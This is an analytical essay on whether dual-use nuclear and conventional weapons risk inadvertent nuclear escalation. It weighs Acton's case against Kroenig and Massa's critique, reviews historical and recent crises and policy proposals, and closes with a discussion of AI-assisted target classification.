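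It is less certain that the false reading helped cause the alert. Two days after the meeting, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told reporters that military intelligence had provided "other indicators" besides apparent Soviet preparations to move troops, but he would not discuss them. Acton thinks these were "almost certainly" the evidence about the ship. *CIA reveals its secret briefings to Presidents Nixon and Ford* (Naftali, 2016) also connects the ship to Kissinger's later remark about "ominous reports in especially sensitive areas". The historian Sergey Radchenko goes further and describes the alert as a reaction to the reports of nuclear cargo.

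Other accounts give the ship a smaller role or none. Quandt (2023), in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, treats Brezhnev's letter as the cause of the alert and the ship as a separate hint of nuclear danger. Quandt, who was on the National Security Council staff and attended most of the crisis meetings, adds that Schlesinger later recalled being concerned but thinking a warhead shipment unlikely. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, also says Brezhnev's letter prompted the alert. The CIA's "probably" reached Nixon after the alert had begun, so it does not settle whether the ship helped cause the alert.

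Acton writes in one place that the false positive "initially catalyzed" the spiral and in another that it contributed to the alert. The second, weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a threat of Soviet intervention might well have been enough on its own to cause the alert.

The evidence that the American alert led to a Soviet one is weaker still. Acton relies on Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, who reported that Moscow gave a "preliminary command" to the rocket forces that needed the most time to prepare. Israelyan wrote that the Soviet Union chose not to respond with a military demonstration. Acton argues in an endnote that the two accounts are compatible, since a preliminary order is not a demonstration and Israelyan might not have known of it. The CIA (1973) reported around October 26 that Soviet military activity was generally normal, although some warships near Crete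 had moved toward the combat area after the alert and then stopped.

Before launch, leaders have time to check a frightening report as well as react to it. In the same crisis, on the morning after the alert, an intercepted Soviet message seemed to show that troops were on their way to Cairo. Quandt recalls that Kissinger immediately asked the Soviet ambassador, who explained that they were a small group of ceasefire observers.

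A freighter is also an odd example of warhead ambiguity, because it is not a dual-use weapon. The Scuds may be a better one. Bergman, in *The Nuclear Secrets of the Yom Kippur War*, quotes Yuval Ne'eman, an adviser to Israel's chief of staff, as recalling that the Americans identified "essentially a Scud unit with nuclear warheads". The chief of staff then ordered Israel's Jericho missiles to deploy. If that is accurate, a false identification of nuclear warheads on dual-use missiles led Israel to deploy missiles of its own, as Acton's argument predicts. But it is not clear who made the mistake. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) attributes it to the Israelis misinterpreting what the Americans had told them. American officials also told the Washington Post that the Scuds probably had conventional warheads, according to Getler, in *Missiles Believed Sent to Egypt*. Stories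 about Israeli nuclear alerts in this war need particular care. When researchers at CNA (2013) investigated a supposed nuclear signal from earlier that October, they found no document that supported it, though they thought Israel had probably raised the readiness of its missiles.

### Misreading what an adversary has

A state that misidentifies weapons may also begin an operation without knowing how dangerous it is. The familiar example is an American strike that destroys Chinese nuclear missiles by mistake. A few such strikes could not eliminate China's nuclear force, but Beijing might think they were the start of a campaign to do so. It could respond with nuclear threats or, at worst, limited nuclear use despite its no-first-use pledge. Acton adds that milder responses, such as putting warheads on missiles, could also make nuclear use more likely later in the war.

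The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss of this kind. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes by October 29, and Defense Secretary McNamara thought large strikes were "almost certain to lead to an invasion". Invading American troops would have faced the nuclear cruise missiles that analysts had missed. But Kennedy and his advisers probably knew that Soviet forces in Cuba also had the Luna, a very short-range nuclear rocket, so they presumably realized that an invasion might meet a nuclear response.

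Acton argues that the cruise missiles still mattered because they could have hit American ships at sea and the base at Guantánamo, which might have made a nuclear war harder to contain than if the Soviets had used only Lunas on Cuban soil. The claim is plausible but fairly narrow. The cruise missiles would have made an invasion more dangerous than Kennedy thought, but he already had reason to think it could turn nuclear.

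A false positive could also lead to escalation. If NATO wrongly believed that a group of Russian cruise missiles was nuclear, and thought Russia very unlikely to use nuclear weapons, it might not attack them. Russia could then use the missiles to do serious conventional damage, and if NATO was losing, it might widen the war. Acton considers this less important than the danger from false negatives.

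### Kroenig and Massa's reply

Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject the idea that entanglement creates a significant risk of inadvertent nuclear war. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, they criticize proponents of this idea for being vague about how such a war would start. Acton, for instance, writes that a state's countermeasures "could feed an escalation spiral or even precipitate nuclear use". Kroenig and Massa ask why any leader would then use nuclear weapons.

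They think the theory depends almost entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state will fire its nuclear weapons if it fears that an enemy is about to destroy them. They call this a false dilemma because a threatened state could instead negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile missiles or put its forces on alert. Any of these would be better than starting a nuclear war with a country that could absorb the attack and retaliate. Firing one or two weapons as a warning would not help much either, since a warning works only if the state can threaten to fire more, and the state in this scenario fears losing the rest.

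They also doubt that a state could act in time. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour and first detected 100 kilometers away would arrive in

100 km ÷ 1,000 km/h = 0.1 hours = 6 minutes

In those six minutes, the state would have to identify the bomber, reach its leaders, get a decision and launch. Many American dual-use weapons are also stealthy, so the state might get no warning.

They argue that states have used dual-use weapons for decades without causing nuclear escalation. During the Korean War, nuclear-capable American B-29s bombed North Korea and fought Soviet fighters while Washington was making nuclear threats. In 1991 the United States attacked Iraq with B-52s and Tomahawk cruise missiles and destroyed much of its command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. Iraq fired Scuds at Israel, which did not respond with nuclear weapons. India used its nuclear-capable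 Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistani forces at Kargil in 1999 and again in later clashes. Both countries apparently used nuclear-capable aircraft in 2019.

The argument about six minutes concerns a weapon already on its way to a target, so it has little force against the mistakes Acton describes, which can last for days or weeks. The false dilemma is a better objection, but it applies only to his point about pressure on China to use its weapons before losing them. Acton mostly describes a series of countermoves, such as alerts, dispersals, threats and conventional attacks, which are nearly the same steps that Kroenig and Massa list as sensible alternatives to nuclear use. They are right that a frightened government would probably choose one of these steps, but Acton's spiral begins with such a choice.

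Kroenig and Massa's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Acton gives evidence that states respond to alerts with alerts of their own, but he never explains in detail why one of them would finally use a nuclear weapon. He suggests that a government might do so to terrify its opponent or to prevent an attack it thought was imminent, but Kroenig and Massa find this kind of decision irrational. An accident or an unauthorized launch would not require such a decision. Kroenig and Massa concede that threatened states might put forces on alert or delegate the authority to fire, and that this could plausibly lead to an accidental detonation. That may be the most convincing explanation of how the alerts Acton describes could end in nuclear use, though he does not develop it.

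The historical cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the fighting between India and Pakistan was limited. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge there has never been a large war between nuclear powers. They also count only nuclear escalation as evidence against their argument, and their discussion of the Cold War leaves out the 1973 alert.

Acton warns against concluding from a few crises that nuclear escalation is very unlikely. If there had been ten comparable and independent crises, each with the same probability p of nuclear use, the probability that all ten would end without it is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 26 percent. Ten peaceful outcomes would therefore rule out only very high risks, which supports Acton's warning. But his own case rests on even fewer crises, so the calculation gives no reason to think the risk is high.

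More detailed work on China supports part of the skeptical view. Kroenig and Massa cite a 2016 paper by Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear specialist, as an example of the "use it or lose it" argument. In a later article in the journal International Security, Wu concluded that the risk of a conventional war between China and the United States inadvertently becoming nuclear was extremely low, though not zero. He argued that enough of China's nuclear force would survive accidental conventional attacks and that its leaders keep tight control over launches. His conclusion is reassuring about American strikes on misidentified missiles, but less so about misread signals, which can alarm a government even when all its missiles are intact.

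### Can ambiguity prevent war?

Kroenig and Massa also argue that dual-use weapons may make nuclear war less likely. These weapons give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming first strike harder. And if leaders believe that hitting a dual-use missile could start a nuclear war, they may leave it alone. The economist Thomas Schelling called the general idea "the threat that leaves something to chance".

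Extra targets protect a nuclear force whether or not anyone fears escalation. North Korea, for example, probably has nuclear warheads for only a small fraction of its missiles, and the United States would have trouble finding the right ones. But ambiguity deters attacks on conventional missiles only if the danger of escalation is believable, and Kroenig and Massa argue that it mostly isn't. They present this deterrent effect as a consequence of their opponents' theory, not as their own view, and advise the United States to keep dual-use weapons on its target lists.

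Some American analysts suspect that China mixes its nuclear and conventional missiles to deter attacks on the conventional ones. Chinese experts generally deny it. When Acton wrote, China's separate nuclear and conventional brigades supported the denial, although the possibility that they shared a command system did not. The reported mixed brigade at Korla now weakens the denial somewhat, but China could have created it to save money or gain flexibility. Two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, argue that Beijing did not set out to entangle its forces but is finding entanglement useful and so is reluctant to undo it. Acton considers the question unsettled.

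Deliberate ambiguity would be risky even if it worked. To make its conventional missiles harder to pick out, China might disperse its nuclear missiles at the same time, earlier in a crisis than it otherwise would. Washington might then think China was preparing for nuclear war when Beijing meant only to protect its conventional missiles.

### The wars since 2020

Since 2022 Russia has fired many Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine. In November 2024 it also attacked the city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile, after notifying Washington. No NATO country is known to have gone on nuclear alert in response. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the useful test is how the United States reacted. American officials worried seriously about Russian nuclear use in 2022, but they said repeatedly that they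 saw no sign of Russia preparing for it. They evidently did not treat every dual-use missile as a nuclear threat. But they were watching the war from outside, with their satellites intact, and Acton is most concerned about a war in which each side attacks the other's surveillance.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian air bases, and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear response, but Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. This is good evidence that a state can lose part of its nuclear-capable force without using the rest. It is weaker evidence of what Russia would have done if the United States had carried out the attack, because Ukraine could not have followed it with a nuclear strike. Most of Russia's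 nuclear weapons were also on missiles and submarines, which the drones did not attack.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test because both countries have nuclear weapons. Over four days they attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones. On May 10 India struck Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire began later that day.

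Kroenig and Massa can count this as another case in which nuclear-armed states fought with conventional weapons, even near sensitive nuclear sites, and then stopped. If the announcement was a nuclear signal, it also fits Acton's view that governments under pressure take steps short of nuclear use. But there is no public evidence that either country mistook a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, so the conflict is not evidence of how they would have behaved after such a mistake.

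## What did Acton propose, what has been done, and would automation help?

States could avoid most of these mistakes by giving up ambiguous weapons, but in his Carnegie Endowment report, Acton calls it highly unlikely that nuclear-armed states will rely on them less. He thinks some might agree not to rely on them more. Most of his proposals therefore aim to make mistakes less likely while states keep the weapons. He addresses his proposals to Washington and asks Chinese and Russian scholars to write their own.

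### Why states keep ambiguous weapons

The simplest reason for a state to use the same type of missile for nuclear and conventional warheads is that, if both must travel similar distances, one type costs much less to develop, operate and maintain than two. A state may also want the ambiguity, because an enemy might hesitate to attack a missile that could be nuclear. Acton accepts that this could be a sound choice for a government that had estimated the benefits and risks accurately.

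He doubts that governments will. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and inadvertent escalation has never led to nuclear use. They also tend to round small probabilities down to zero. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.01 percent chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $100, but research suggests people are more willing to insure against the first.

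The way governments buy weapons adds to the neglect. Officials compare costs in dollars, and nobody can put a credible price on a slightly higher chance of nuclear war. The State Department is the natural agency to work on reducing nuclear risks, but it has little influence over what the Pentagon buys. Congress has that influence but rarely has the votes to block a weapon over escalation risks. Its refusal to fund the conventional Trident was an exception. American officials also regularly see Chinese exercises and missile tests that remind them why they might want new weapons, but they don't see the danger of misidentifying one until a crisis.

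This account draws on general psychology and on how Washington works, so it explains American behavior better than Chinese or Russian behavior. Ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain why China has not separated its missiles. McQuarrie, citing the nuclear analyst Fiona Cunningham, writes that Chinese nuclear experts are now well aware of it.

### Restraint in buying new weapons

Acton wants the U.S. secretary of defense to require a formal assessment of escalation risks before the Pentagon acquires any new category of ambiguous weapon. A civilian-led team would write the assessment, because acquisition staff generally lack the expertise. Officials could still buy the weapon after reading it. Acton expects them to give the risks too little weight, but thinks some attention is better than none.

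Acton's first candidate for an assessment was a planned nuclear-armed cruise missile for the U.S. Navy. The missile might have no conventional version, but the Navy would almost certainly put it on attack submarines or surface ships that now carry only conventional weapons. An adversary would then have reason to wonder whether any vessel of that type was carrying nuclear weapons.

Parthemore and Dill (2024), in *Paint the B-52s Brightly*, recount that the first Trump administration planned the missile, the Biden administration dropped it, and Congress revived it by funding it and ordering that it become a formal program. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Navy's strategic weapons programs, raised the risk of confusion at a congressional hearing in May 2024, saying that anyone combining nuclear and conventional missions had to be "very careful to segregate those". Senator Mark Kelly worried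 instead that the new missile would get in the way of conventional operations the Navy needed more.

Work on the missile continues, according to *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026), an article for an advocacy group that opposes the missile. Donlevy also reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill allowing the Pentagon to develop two more "theater-range" nuclear weapons. American policy on this class of weapon has therefore moved away from restraint since 2020.

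Acton also proposed that the United States, China and Russia jointly agree not to acquire ambiguous intercontinental missiles. He thinks escalation risks probably grow with range, and in 2020 no nuclear-armed state seemed to have such a weapon. Under a ban, all three would surely keep their intercontinental ballistic missiles nuclear. They could still build long-range gliders, but each country would have to make all of them nuclear or all of them conventional. Russia would probably choose nuclear ones, because it developed gliders mainly to get past American missile defenses, and the United States would probably choose conventional ones. The United States would benefit because the ban would limit new conventional threats to its territory, which Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles can already reach.

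China and Russia probably want ambiguous intercontinental missiles more than the United States does, so they might see the ban as a trick to give the United States an advantage. China has few other ways to hit the United States with conventional weapons. Acton suggests adding something that China and Russia want, but leaves it to them to say what.

A ban would be harder to agree on now than in 2020, when the three countries could have promised not to build something none of them had. In 2023 the Pentagon wrote that China "may be exploring" conventional intercontinental missiles, and by the end of 2025 it counted one version of the DF-27 as fielded. A conventional DF-27 wouldn't violate Acton's ban if observers could reliably tell it from a nuclear missile. But it isn't even clear from public evidence whether China's 612 Brigade has the DF-27 or the nuclear DF-31AG. Under a ban, China might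 have to give up a missile or show how it differs from the nuclear ones.

### Telling others which weapons are nuclear

Acton proposes that the United States, China and Russia declare, publicly or privately, whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and update these declarations when they modify a weapon. A believable Russian declaration would have settled American doubts about whether the SSC-5 coastal missile had a nuclear role. But the United States would learn nothing new from a Chinese declaration that the DF-26 is dual-use.

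Other governments would also have to believe the declarations. Russian officials have said they fear that future American gliders will be dual-use, even though the United States says they will be conventional only. Small allies had the same difficulty in the Cold War. Norway and Denmark had only conventional warheads for their Honest Johns, American artillery rockets that could also carry nuclear ones. Parthemore and Dill write that Norwegian and Danish leaders worried that adversaries would suspect the United States of secretly keeping nuclear warheads nearby.

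Acton's more ambitious idea is for the three countries to privately discuss any visible differences between their nuclear and conventional weapons. China might reveal, for example, whether different support vehicles accompany its nuclear missiles. This could help with the DF-26, but information that lets American forces avoid China's nuclear missiles would also let them find and destroy those missiles. Acton recognizes this and thinks the talks may have to be part of arms control that makes the countries feel their nuclear forces are safer.

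One precedent is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which required nuclear and conventional heavy bombers to look different. A later memorandum listed the features to check, including small fairings on the wings of B-52s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let a Soviet factory keep making launchers for permitted missiles if the launchers had a different number of axles from those of the banned SS-20. Such marks worked for counting weapons in peacetime, with inspectors to confirm them, but they would be less reliable in a war.

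Those treaties have lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. Parthemore and Dill had urged the United States to keep nuclear and conventional B-52s distinguishable by appearance or by base if it gave any conventional B-52s a nuclear role again after the treaty expired. The Air Force could do this without anyone else's agreement.

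Pakistan has separated some of its forces by organization. In August 2025, three months after its fighting with India, it announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, separate from the command that operates its nuclear ones. If India can learn which bases and launchers belong to each command, it should find Pakistani missiles easier to identify, at least until launchers from both commands disperse into the same areas.

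Governments have done more about launch notifications, which are advance notices of missile tests. These notices help other countries avoid mistaking a test for an attack. They don't address the mistake Acton describes, because they give no information about the warhead on a missile in its garrison. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues consider the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union a model because it has outlasted periods of extreme tension. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and fear of intelligence gathering. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues found it hopeful that China told Washington in advance about a 2024 intercontinental missile test over the Pacific.

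The next such test, on July 6, 2026, was less encouraging. China fired a nuclear-capable missile from a submarine into the Pacific, and a State Department official said that the countries China did notify had "only two hours' notice at best", according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China's defense ministry called its advance notice a sign of openness, according to *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026) in People's Daily Online. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice that includes the class of missile, the launch window and the direction of flight, according to Popov's *США и еще 40 стран потребовали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки* (2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti. Washington and Beijing cannot yet agree on what counts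 as adequate notice of a planned test, so private talks about the vehicles around a DF-26 are probably a long way off.

### Planning for mistakes

Acton considers military planning the most promising area, and the United States could change its own plans without a treaty. He wants planners to assume that each side may misidentify the other's weapons. Before approving a strike with or against ambiguous weapons, decision-makers should receive a written assessment of the escalation risks, much as they already receive legal reviews. If the strike would target ambiguous weapons, intelligence analysts should state how confident they are about what those weapons carry.

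This would help when analysts had doubts that might otherwise not reach the president. It would have done little about the cruise missiles in Cuba, because the analysts who misidentified them had no doubts to report. The proposal therefore works best when analysts know they are uncertain, but Acton worries more about analysts who are confident and wrong.

Acton would also prefer that the United States never use ambiguous weapons to send nuclear signals, but he stops short of recommending this. Dual-use aircraft are almost certainly its preferred means of sending them. The main alternative is ballistic missile submarines, which carry only nuclear missiles. Showing one to an adversary could make it easier to destroy, and one near the adversary's coast might also look like preparation for a sudden attack. Acton therefore suggests keeping some aircraft out of a conventional war, or telling the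 adversary which units are involved and that they are nuclear-armed.

For conventional operations, Acton suggests the opposite message. If no American aircraft were carrying nuclear weapons, Washington could say so and repeat it until loading began. But when the assurances stopped, the adversary would know that loading had probably started, perhaps at the worst moment of a crisis. A government at war also has little reason to trust its enemy's word, and American officials deliberately misled Moscow about the B-29s in 1948.

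An honest message can still be misread. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A simulation is only modest evidence of what real governments would do, but Acton's assurances would have to overcome this sort of misreading.

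Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist on China's nuclear policy, thinks such misreadings are widespread. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that Beijing and Washington each see their own nuclear policy as a response to the other's and often don't realize how threatening their own looks. He sees little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future and recommends more transparency, clearer signals and restraint. These are roughly the kind of modest steps Acton favored in 2020, although Zhao is writing about the whole nuclear relationship.

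After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. A dependable line between the militaries would let them send each other assurances, as Kissinger did when he called the Soviet ambassador in 1973.

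### Could software tell the difference?

Acton's chapters do not discuss automation, so applying his argument to it requires inference. Automation's usefulness would depend heavily on whether the software detects a launch, identifies a weapon before launch or advises leaders.

To detect a launch, infrared satellites measure the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars measure an object's position and speed. Neither measures what is inside a warhead, though better software might still prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported a nonexistent American missile attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, blame that error on a malfunction in a partly automated system.

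Before launch, cameras record the outside of a vehicle, and radiation detectors generally have to be close to a warhead to notice it. If a nuclear-armed DF-26 and a conventional one look identical, software receives the same picture of both and has to give the same answer. In terms of probability, if

P(picture | nuclear) = P(picture | conventional)

then P(nuclear | picture) = P(nuclear), and the picture has added nothing. Software can still search for indirect clues, such as support vehicles, and follow many launchers at once. But it would have few confirmed examples to learn from, because China rarely puts nuclear warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Better tracking also has a cost. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state whose mobile launchers are easy to find may doubt that it could retaliate, which could increase the pressure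 to strike first.

Suppose there are clues, and a program uses them to classify 100 launchers, 20 of them nuclear-armed. It classifies 90 percent of each type correctly.

| | Program's answer: nuclear | Program's answer: conventional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear-armed** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Conventionally armed** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 launchers it labels conventional, 2 are nuclear-armed, so each label is about 97 percent reliable. If a commander strikes 10 of the 74 at random, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear weapon is

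1 − (64/74 × 63/73) ≈ 25 percent

Without the program, striking 10 of the 100 at random would carry a risk of about 90 percent. The program therefore helps a commander who was going to strike anyway. But a commander who would have held back at 90 percent might go ahead after seeing "97 percent" beside each target, and so take a one-in-four risk that holding back would have avoided. Striking 30 of the 74 would raise that risk to about 65 percent.

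Such errors could reach leaders even if no computer has authority to launch. Shanahan, a retired U.S. Air Force general, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable thought using AI to advise leaders could be extremely risky, but using it to process surveillance data could reduce risk. The two uses are hard to separate, because a label from an image program may end up in a president's briefing as a fact. In his 2025 article, Shanahan called for officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Analysts could include that disclosure with the statement of confidence that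 Acton wants them to give before a strike.

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The 2024 agreement doesn't cover conventional strikes, in which a human commander could bomb a nuclear missile because a program had mislabeled it as conventional.
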